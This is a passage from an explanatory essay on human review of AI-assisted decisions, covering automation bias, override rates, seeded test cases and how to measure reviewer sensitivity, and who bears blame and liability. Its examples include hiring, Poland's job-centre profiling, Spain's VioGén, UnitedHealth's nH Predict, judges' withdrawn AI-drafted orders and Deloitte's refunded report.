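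Forcing designs have also failed in some studies. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, mentions studies in which forcing designs made automation bias worse.

In the hiring example, hiding the colour until the recruiter has recorded her view is still worth trying. If this takes ten seconds per file, it adds just over three hours a month for the 1,200 red applications. But with only 90 seconds for each file, she may well enter "reject" every time to reach the next screen, which would make her first answer worthless.

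### Keeping attention on files that are usually right

Having enough time helps only if the recruiter uses it to read carefully. At ten full readings an hour, and assuming 5% of the red ratings are wrong, she finds on average one suitable applicant every two hours, while the other 19 readings only confirm the red rating.

Sterz and colleagues treat this as a matter of self-control. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and whose mind wanders because almost nothing happens. They don't consider this a personal failing, since a normal person in that job could not help it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same idea to job design and recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy. For example, a recruiter could alternate red applications with interviews and choose when in the day to read the applications.

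Reviewers can also become less attentive the longer they use a tool. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which tools that gave direct answers made people more reliant on them. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, those people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A hiring tool could therefore seem successful for months because it saves time, while its users lose the habit of checking it.

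### Targets and the price of an override

Employers undermine the last condition, fitting intentions, most directly, because they decide what reviewers are paid and praised for. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also watch for unfairness. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable, doing one task well means doing the other badly.

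Incentives can even make people avoid information. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a translated Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers reviewing real applications for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system considered one applicant riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to, especially when their bonus depended on repayment. Giving reviewers easy access to the AI's reasons is therefore not enough if they benefit from not knowing them.

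A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth concerns much more direct pressure. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients' families, who sued in November 2023, allege that the insurer stopped paying when the estimated time ran out, against the advice of the patients' doctors, and that managers disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the estimate. The news site STAT had reported that naviHealth told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the estimate, and later within 1%.

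A margin of 1% leaves almost no room for judgement. Suppose an employee handles 20 patients with an estimated stay of 20 days each. That is 400 days in total, which she can exceed by only four. If one patient needs an extra week, she has to send others home early or miss her target, even if she has full permission to extend the stay and good evidence that the patient needs it.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the families pursue claims that the insurer had breached its contracts and its duty of good faith. He did not rule on whether managers had held staff to the estimate. The families also allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That figure is limited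 evidence of the tool's error rate because, by the families' own account, only a tiny share of patients appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases.

Paying reviewers a bonus for each error they find would give them a reason to look, but it becomes expensive as the system improves. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that more reliable AI makes it harder and costlier to motivate people to oversee it. In the hiring example, if the share of wrong red ratings fell from the assumed 5% to 1%, the recruiter would find a fifth as many errors per hour, so the bonus for each would have to be five times as large to make the search equally worthwhile. Such a bonus would also tempt her to override correct ratings.

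Removing the penalties for disagreement takes fewer resources. Many organisations ask for a written explanation only when a reviewer overrides the system. These explanations help them find faults, but Sterz and colleagues suspect that a reviewer who has to file a report after an override may let the output stand if she cannot think of a good explanation. In the hiring example, suppose the form takes three minutes while agreement takes one click. At 90 seconds per application, each override then uses the time for two others.

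The employer could instead require the same paperwork for agreeing and disagreeing. Filling in the three-minute form for all 1,200 red applications would take 60 hours, the recruiter's whole month, so the paperwork would have to be shorter. A one-line note naming the fact in the application that decided the matter might take 20 seconds, or about 6 hours and 40 minutes for all the red applications. The longer forms for her 75 overrides (18 right and 57 wrong on the earlier assumptions) took 3 hours and 45 minutes, so the change would add nearly three hours a month.

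In that time she could have read about 39 red applications in full instead of skimming them, and perhaps rescued one more suitable person. Equal paperwork is worth it if it leads her to make even a couple of correct overrides she would otherwise have avoided, provided it does not encourage many wrong ones. The employer also loses detail about each override, but it can ask for a longer explanation when several notes point to the same fault.

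The scheme fails if the software fills in the note whenever she agrees, because agreeing becomes effortless again. She could also paste "insufficient experience" into 1,100 files. Requiring her to point to a particular line of the application makes that harder, though a determined person with a target to meet will still get around the requirement.

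## Testing whether the review works

An employer cannot tell from the signatures whether a recruiter reads the applications. It most likely already has the *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the AI output. Critics of two public systems, in Poland and Spain, have cited low override rates as evidence of weak review. Both systems added up weighted questionnaire answers rather than using machine learning, but officials had to review the results in much the same way.

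### Clerks in Poland, police in Spain

The Polish job centres' system put about 30% of unemployed people in the lowest of three categories, where they got very little help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. Other counts were higher, but still below 4%. Clerks rarely changed results mainly because they lacked time to consider them in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

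Job centre clerks disagreed with the system more than the override rate suggests. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A clerk who picks the answers that lead to the category she wants has in effect overridden the system, but she is logged as agreeing with it.

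Poland's audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court objected that the government, not parliament, had decided which data the system used. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007, estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Its score helps determine how much protection the woman gets. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that police accepted about 95% of the scores. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the same figure but takes it from a 2014 study, so the figure may describe practice from more than a decade ago.

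Martinez, Garcia and colleagues point out that officers could also raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thought a score was too high had to keep it, and would appear in the statistics as having accepted it.

Police had evaluated 247 women who were later killed, and had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk, according to figures cited in Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* (2026). Those deaths are a strong reason to examine the reviews, but they don't show how many other low scores officers raised in time. Outsiders could not find out, because the government had neither released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness nor allowed an outside audit, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

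Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which requires police to enter more information and can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. Under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since 30 June 2025, officers may still change the score only upwards, if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. This limit is defensible because a score that is too low is likely to do more harm than one that is too high. But the override rate will still leave out cases where an officer thinks the score is too high.

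### Two recruiters with the same override rate

In the hiring example, 5% of the 1,200 red ratings each month are assumed to be wrong. Suppose that a recruiter catches 30% of the wrong ones and overrides 1% of the right ones. (Earlier calculations assumed 5% false overrides, so she is more cautious than the recruiter there.) Her override rate is

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0245, or 2.45%

A colleague reads nothing and overrides 2.45% of the red ratings at random.

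| | Recruiter who reads | Colleague who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2.45% | 2.45% |
| Catch rate | 30% | 2.45% |
| Suitable applicants rescued, out of 60 | 18 | 1 or 2 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited, out of 1,140 | 11 | 28 |

A manager cannot tell them apart from the override rate alone. Overall accuracy is not much better. The recruiter who reads the files gets 95.6% of these decisions right, while someone who approves every red rating without opening a file gets 95%.

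The override rate also depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If a better version cut the share of wrong ratings from 5% to 1%, the same recruiter's override rate would fall to about 1.3%, even if she worked exactly as before. Her manager might conclude that she had stopped paying attention.

The catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the share of wrong outputs. Clerks openly changed 1% of the Polish results, so if 5% were wrong, they corrected at most a fifth of the mistakes this way. The 5% is an assumption, because the Polish labour ministry had tuned the scoring to put a preset share of people in each category and left no independent measure of who belonged where. For VioGén, the same assumption gives an upper limit of 100%, which doesn't narrow the range of possible catch rates.

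A very low override rate is therefore a reason to look closer. Britain's ICO took a similar view in a 2019 blog post summarised by Data Protection Report. It wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for disagreeing

*Signal detection theory* is a way of measuring how well people pick out a signal from noise. It separates two things that the override rate mixes up: a reviewer's *sensitivity* (*d′*), which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her *threshold*, which is how much evidence she needs before she disagrees. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

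Suppose each application leaves the recruiter with an impression of how doubtful the red rating is. Wrong ratings usually look more doubtful than right ones, but some right ones look doubtful too. In the basic version of the model, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right ratings and one for wrong. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines *d′* as the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At zero the curves coincide, and the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of rating apart. An employer can calculate it from two shares:

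*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(share of right outputs overridden)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the recruiter who reads, *z*(0.30) is −0.52 and *z*(0.01) is −2.33, so her *d′* is about 1.8. Her colleague's two shares are equal, so his *d′* is 0.

The same formula works for the reviewers in earlier calculations:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Right outputs overridden | *d′* |
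|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who picks at random | 2.45% | 2.45% | 0 |
| Recruiter with 90 seconds per file (assumed earlier) | 30% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Recruiter who reads, in this section | 30% | 1% | 1.8 |
| The same recruiter with a lower threshold | 56% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Recruiter with six minutes per file (assumed earlier) | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Clinicians in the knee-scan experiment | 67% | Under 1% | At least 2.7 |

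The lower threshold makes the recruiter readier to disagree, but no better at judging applications. She invites 34 of the 60 suitable people instead of 18, but also 57 unsuitable ones instead of 11. If an employer considers this a good trade, her original threshold was too high, and the employer should make disagreeing easier, for instance by dropping an extra form, rather than train her to judge applications better. Giving her six minutes per file, by contrast, does improve her judgement.

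Some reluctance to disagree with an automated aid is rational. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best strategy for someone with such an aid is to use two thresholds, requiring less evidence to conclude that something is wrong when the aid has raised an alarm than when it hasn't. A recruiter should likewise want more evidence to contradict a score that is usually right than to agree with it. Her reluctance becomes automation bias if she wants more evidence than the score's record justifies.

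Screen design can shift this threshold without changing the usual test results. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI, because two designs can score the same on both but lead to different kinds of mistakes. It found that screen design affected expert users too.

Low sensitivity is not always the reviewer's fault. If the screen never showed her the covering letter, training her to read more carefully won't help.

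Unfair outputs are harder to test for than inaccurate ones, because people may disagree about what counts as a miss. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring example in which a system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is three-quarters of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness, but the reviewer or her supervisor often has to decide whether to treat it as unfair. With ten women and ten men, the difference is one person. An employer should decide which differences count as unfair before it tests its reviewers.

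### Seeded cases

To measure a catch rate, the employer needs outputs that it already knows are wrong. A *seeded case* is a test case with a known right answer, placed unannounced in the reviewer's ordinary work.

Airports have used this method for many years under the name *threat image projection*. Software inserts a stored image of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software shows her that the threat was fictional and records whether she spotted it. Nobody has to carry a real weapon through the airport, and the test delays the passenger by a few seconds at most.

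The method is useful partly because people miss rare things more often. In an experiment that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported in 2005, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that rarity mainly makes people need more evidence before they report a target, and has little effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of wrong outputs at work than in laboratory tests where wrong outputs are common.

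An employer could build and run seeded cases like this:

1. **Collect real faults.** Complaints, successful appeals and past overrides are good sources. The set should include wrong scores and also omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a qualification.
2. **Settle the right answer.** Several experienced people judge each application without the AI rating, and the employer keeps only those on which they agree. This removes the hardest cases, so the measured catch rate will probably be somewhat too high.
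3. **Let the AI system make the mistake, if possible.** An invented application that the real tool wrongly marks red is more realistic than one whose colour somebody changed by hand.
4. **Hide the cases.** They should arrive on ordinary days among ordinary files, with plausible names, dates and attachments, and the employer should use each one only once per team. Someone outside the team keeps the list. Recruiters should know that tests happen, but not when.
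5. **Protect real people.** The applicants must be fictional, and nobody should ever plant an error in a real person's file. The software has to remove the case before it takes up an interview slot, enters the hiring statistics or becomes training data for the AI.
6. **Tell the reviewer the result soon afterwards**, with the evidence she could have used.

The fifth step takes more care in some offices than others. In an asylum office, for example, a caseworker might book an interpreter or order a medical report for a fictitious applicant, so somebody has to intercept those requests.

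Seeding wrong ratings might also make the recruiter more alert than usual, which would distort the test. Adding 50 wrong red ratings in one month would raise the share of wrong ratings from 5% to 8.8%. Spreading them over six months would raise it only to 5.7%.

The employer can count false overrides without a second set of seeded cases. It can have somebody else judge the 29 applications that the recruiter moves out of red each month, without telling that person why they were chosen.

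### How many cases are enough

If a recruiter catches 15 of 50 seeded cases, her measured catch rate is 30%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%.

| Seeded cases caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval | Recruiter's time at 90 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% | 15 minutes |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 19–44% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24–37% | 5 hours |

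Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Building the cases will usually cost more than reviewing them, so the employer should first decide which differences matter. Fifty cases are enough to show that the recruiter catches fewer than half the mistakes, but too few to rank her against a colleague who caught 20 of 50, because the difference between them could easily be luck.

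The interval also accounts only for chance, not for differences between seeded cases and real mistakes. A single average can hide a type of fault the reviewer tends to miss, so separate results for each type are more useful. If the recruiter catches the mistake for 15 of 25 applicants who explain a career break in a covering letter and for none of 25 who don't, her overall rate is still 30%, but her rate for applicants without an explanation is probably below about 13%.

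A missed seeded case doesn't show why the recruiter missed it. To test for automation bias, which the draft European standard covers in a separate clause, the employer can give recruiters similar applications with and without the wrong rating. In the knee-scan experiment, which made this comparison, clinicians' accuracy was about ten points lower when they saw a wrong AI diagnosis. That difference measures the harm from the advice, whereas the whole miss rate also includes errors the clinicians would have made without it.

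### Looking again at the cases where everyone agreed

Seeded cases can test only for faults that somebody has thought of. To find others, the employer can give a second person a random sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, without showing them the rating or the first decision. If the employer acts quickly on this *blind re-review*, it can still invite real applicants it wrongly rejected.

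In the hiring example, the recruiter who reads the applications agrees with 1,171 red ratings a month, 42 of them for suitable applicants. A random sample of 50 of those ratings has about a 16% chance of including no suitable applicants, so finding none in a sample that small is weak evidence that the review works.

A sample of 100 files would contain three or four suitable candidates. A second recruiter who spent six minutes on each file would need ten hours. With the 70% catch rate and 5% false override rate assumed earlier, she would pick out about seven people, of whom only two or three would be suitable. The employer therefore can't treat every disagreement as the first recruiter's mistake, and needs a third person, ideally from the department with the vacancy, to settle them.

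Time per case is easier to collect. A long time proves little, since the recruiter may have left the file open while doing something else, but a very short time can show that she did not read it. Averages can mislead too. A recruiter who averages about 90 seconds might spend 20 seconds on each of 1,100 applications and 14 minutes on each of the other 100. It is better to look at the whole distribution and at how often she decided without opening the application.

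Appeals and complaints show which mistakes hurt people enough for them to object, and each one that succeeds can become a seeded case. But they are a poor measure of how many mistakes occur. Domestic violence victims interviewed by The New York Times rarely knew that an algorithm had played a part in their cases, so an absence of appeals may mean only that nobody knew what to appeal. A person deciding an appeal may also repeat the mistake if she starts from the same AI summary.

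### How tests go wrong

The most tempting mistake is to turn the override rate into a quota. An employer that knows 5% of red ratings are wrong might require recruiters to override 5% of them. A recruiter could meet the quota by inviting 60 red-rated applicants at random. On average, only three of them would be suitable.

A bonus for catches alone also gives recruiters a reason to override correct ratings, so the employer should always report false overrides next to the catch rate. If both rise, the recruiter may just have lowered her threshold for overriding.

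Staff who fear punishment for a miss will also try to recognise the tests. They may warn each other about an applicant with an odd postcode, and the catch rate will then rise while real mistakes get through as before. It is safer to use results from seeded cases to improve the work than to decide bonuses or dismissals, at least until there are enough results to judge one person reliably.

A test can mislead if it is too easy or if its conditions differ from those of the job. A CV full of garbled text tests whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they would notice a plausible score that is wrong. If a recruiter gets six minutes per file during the test and 90 seconds afterwards, a good result shows only that she can do the work when she has enough time. A good result in one office also may not hold in another. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish clerks who worked under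 a national policy and different local managers, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how they oversaw the system.

### What to change after a bad result

The employer should decide what catch rate it needs before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. Suppose it can tolerate at most 30 wrongful rejections a month among applicants rated red. If 60 of those ratings are wrong each month, the recruiter must catch at least half. A result of 15 out of 50 fails, because the top of the confidence interval is 44%. If the minimum were 40%, the result would be inconclusive, and the employer would need to test more cases. When the decision is as serious as an asylum refusal, the organization should add safeguards until it has enough cases.

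What to change depends on the pattern:

| Result | Likely problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| She catches many more mistakes when she has more time | Workload | Fewer cases per shift, or more staff |
| She misses them even with enough time and the original documents | Knowledge or skill | Training, or a reviewer who knows the field |
| She misses many but almost never overrides a right output | A threshold that is too high | Let her decide without permission, and remove penalties for disagreeing |
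| Her overrides do more harm than good | Poor judgement in this type of case | Better information, or a different reviewer |
| Nobody catches a particular fault | The AI system, or what it shows | Correct it, and suspend its use for the affected cases until then |

If a reviewer's overrides do more harm than good, it is usually better to give her cases to someone who judges them well than to take away her power to override. If she has to sign decisions she cannot change and nobody else reviews them, those decisions may count as solely automated in data protection law. The employer should also retest a reviewer before moving her, since a run of bad luck can look like bad judgement.

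More authority helps in only some of these situations. A recruiter who spots wrong ratings but needs a manager's approval to act should get level 2 authority, so that she can decide by herself. Giving the same authority to a recruiter who cannot tell right ratings from wrong ones would mostly produce more false overrides.

A fault that nobody catches should go to the person with level 4 authority, who can stop the system. If recruiters miss all 25 seeded applicants with an unexplained career break, that person should pause rejections of real applicants with such breaks. Before rejections resume, the employer should run new applications with the same fault through the corrected tool. If the tool still marks them red, more careful review will not solve the problem, because the file contains nothing to show that the rating is wrong.

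## Who answers for the decision, and when a signature is the wrong safeguard

When an employer discovers that hundreds of applicants were wrongly rejected because of a score, the log shows that a recruiter signed the rejections. But she did not design the score, buy the tool or decide how many files she had to clear in a morning.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and the system keeps its reputation.

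One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started it, and the designers had left out the water-level indicator the operators needed.

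In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

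Elish also explains how rules can assign blame in advance. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if a confusing handover causes an accident, only the pilot can have failed. A vendor does much the same by calling its hiring tool "decision support" and stating that the recruiter makes every decision. Each wrong rejection is then the recruiter's mistake by definition.

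Elish selected a few famous accidents and studied how the American public assigned blame, not who was legally liable. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of knowing something was wrong, and investigators had months to find the cause before the press reported it. Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed when they appear to have had a chance to prevent the harm. An override button creates that appearance, whether or not the reviewer could realistically have known when to use it.

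### Oversight rules that protect bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt systems they should not use. An agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its staff and then answer critics by pointing out that staff check it. Austria's employment service did both, calling its algorithm precise but also a mere "second opinion".

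In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had himself admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system in a largely Black city even though it was known to be inaccurate on Black faces.

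Green would require an agency to justify a high-stakes system in two stages before using it. First, the agency publishes a report explaining why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and giving evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, initially with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor those staff afterwards. Second, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which departments may not use until the city council agrees.

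His first criticism now looks too sweeping, given how many mistakes the knee-scan clinicians and the Allegheny County child-welfare workers caught. But the proposal does not depend on every reviewer failing, since an agency whose reviewers passed the tests could go ahead. A more serious objection is that testing and approval take time, during which officials decide without the system and may do worse. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have. Vendors also update their software, so an agency would have to repeat the tests or rely on results for a version it no longer uses.

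The second criticism is harder to answer. A perfect reviewer can only make a system more accurate, and Green points out that some systems would be unjust even if they were always right. A city that objects to constant surveillance would not want more accurate surveillance, and good reviewers could make the surveillance harder for opponents to stop.

### What a person can add besides accuracy

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, reply in effect that it is unfair to judge every reviewer by the errors she corrects. They list nine jobs that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human. She might correct mistakes, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of the person affected, or be accountable. She might also slow the process down, help people deal with the system, keep a job from being automated, or show that somebody has done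 something about the risk.

These jobs need different people and powers. A clerk who explains a decision to an applicant needs to understand it and have time to talk, while someone whose job is to stop the system needs access to the controls. If a rule requires only "a human in the loop", nobody can tell whether that person is succeeding.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. In the weaker version, the person has to do something for the applicant, such as consider unusual circumstances or let him contest the result. Doing so can matter even if the number of errors stays the same. A man who has lost a benefit may want to tell his side to a named official who can respond.

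The strong version cannot justify much of what organisations call review. A recruiter who signs 1,200 rejections without reading the applications shows the applicants no more respect than an automatic rejection would. The weaker version is persuasive, but it mostly supports having a person hear applicants' objections. Someone who signs beforehand and never hears from the applicant does little to protect the applicant's right to challenge the decision.

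A person's name on a decision may also lead people to accept it when they ought to challenge it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person could therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if that person's explanation is wrong. Green has a similar worry.

A comparison from Michigan supports both the case for human review and the case against relying on it. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Of the fraud findings made without human review, 93% were wrong, according to a later audit, compared with 44% of those made with review. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but human review probably prevented many false accusations. Even so, an agency should fix or abandon a system if 44% of its fraud findings are wrong after review.

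### Two judges and their withdrawn orders

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order cited an appeal ruling that did not exist, invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people, according to *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert. Three weeks earlier, the New Jersey judge Julien Neals issued a faulty opinion in a securities case.

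Both orders went out in the judges' names, but assistants had used the AI. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk had drafted his order with Perplexity, an AI search tool. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had done research with ChatGPT, against a policy that the judge had communicated only verbally. Both judges said that an early draft had gone out before the usual rounds of review, but neither said whether he had read it.

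The judges and their staff could have checked everything that was wrong. They had the law, the parties' names and the earlier rulings, and looking up a citation takes minutes. Their authority was also clear. The approval step failed because the court could publish an order that had skipped it.

In both cases, the defendants' lawyers did the checking that found the errors. Both judges withdrew their orders and took unspecified action over the assistants' conduct. The teachers' side in the Mississippi case was also harmed when, in October 2026, an appeals court cancelled an injunction that Wingate had since granted and gave the case to another judge. The fake citations were probably not the only reason, because the appeals court also objected to how he had applied the law.

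Neals now has a written ban on generative AI for research and drafting. Wingate requires a second clerk to review each draft independently and attaches a printout of every case the draft cites. The printouts are probably the better safeguard, since nobody can print a case that does not exist, while a second clerk might trust the first. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had meanwhile issued interim guidance advising court staff to verify all AI output and reminding those who approve the use of AI that they are accountable for the work.

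Lawyers have faced more direct penalties. *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)* (Lat, 2026) describes a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides filed documents with fabricated citations. The judge fined the two lawyers who had prepared the filings $2,500 and $3,500, and the two local lawyers who had signed them without review $1,000 each. She removed all four from the case. Penalising the signers seems fair because they could have checked the filings and had the power to refuse to sign them.

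### Deloitte's partly refunded report

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the rules for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the report contained three references to nonexistent academic works and an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

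Deloitte put its name to the report, and the department accepted and published it. Either could have looked up the references and the judgment. Instead, an academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, then demanded an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, which is about 22% of the contract's original value. Taxpayers paid the rest. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department, and a new version of the report had a rewritten reference list and more than a dozen deletions. After a fake reference is deleted, someone still has to check whether the claim it supported is true.

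Deloitte and the judges can fairly be blamed for the errors, because they could have found them with ordinary care. A recruiter who confirms a score shouldn't be held to the same standard, because she can't look up whether 38 out of 100 is right.

### Liability in the EU

Fines under the AI Act and the GDPR fall on organisations, so a recruiter employed by one will not normally be fined herself. She may still face discipline at work, a professional sanction or a negligence claim under national law.

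The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove such claims when the evidence lies inside an AI system, but withdrew it in February 2025 and has not replaced it. According to Wilson and colleagues, the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human was involved. The withdrawal removed both that incentive and the help for claimants. People who sue now must rely on national rules, and the reviewer who signed the letter may be the easiest person to identify.

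The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date. They make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

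The directive's rules give manufacturers less reason to blame reviewers. If a defective diagnostic tool and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. But the directive covers only death, injury and damage to property or data, so it does not help a person who wrongly loses a job or a loan. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an American law review article, proposes a broader shift of liability from the people in the loop to the people outside it, partly because AI companies use contracts to limit what they owe.

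Higher penalties might also improve oversight itself. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models this for penalties that a firm promises to its customers in a contract. (Bauer runs a compliance consultancy.) In the model, a firm sells AI-assisted work and says that its staff can step in when the AI fails. Customers cannot see whether this is true, so the firm promises to pay an amount *L* if the work fails and the customer can prove it. To compensate customers fully on average, the payment must satisfy

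*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

where *v* is the value of the contract and *θ* is the chance of proving a failure. For a €100,000 contract and an 85% chance of proof, the firm must promise at least €118,000. If the customer checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, the check may miss the same errors. Should that lower the chance of proof to 60%, the payment rises to €167,000. Deloitte's refund was about 0.22 times the value of its contract.

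The firm also needs enough money or insurance to pay, and a court willing to enforce more than the actual loss. English courts can do so if the penalty is proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that judges will treat capable human backup as such an interest only if the penalties people expect are large enough to distinguish capable firms from the rest. This makes expectations self-fulfilling. In his figures for England, if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, enforcement rises to four times the loss. If they expect less, it falls to plain compensation, and firms cannot use penalties to prove that their staff are capable. A long enough gap in insurance could cause that fall, and restoring the insurance would not reverse it.

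These results depend on strong assumptions: that courts enforce either the maximum or bare compensation, that firms always write the maximum into their contracts, and that each firm either builds up its staff's ability or abandons it. Bauer chose the figures to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. A computer has checked that the core of the proof follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions may still be wrong.

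The model does not support fining reviewers, because its penalties fall on the firm, which decides how many staff to employ and how to train them. Bauer also argues that only a promise to pay can show customers that the staff are capable. Seeded cases are another way to show this, since a customer could ask for the reviewers' catch rate on them before signing the contract.

### When something else works better

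An organisation should ask what it wants the signature to achieve, because something else may achieve it better. Crootof and colleagues suggest improving accuracy with audits and performance targets, justifying decisions with published reasons, and protecting dignity with a right to contest decisions.

Green would mostly automate a decision if it needs little individual judgement and the system is trustworthy enough for the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the system is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without the algorithm. If only one of these is true, he would also leave the decision to people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

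| Alternative | Better than a sign-off when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automation with notice and a human appeal | The system is accurate and a mistake is quick to reverse | Some people with good grounds never appeal |
| Sampling after the fact | Decisions are numerous, minor and reversible | Some people suffer the mistake before anyone finds it |
| A human decision without AI | The decision turns on individual judgement, or nobody can check the output | It is slower, and people make mistakes too |
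| Not using the system | Its purpose is unjust, or it is too unreliable to oversee | The organisation gives up any benefits |

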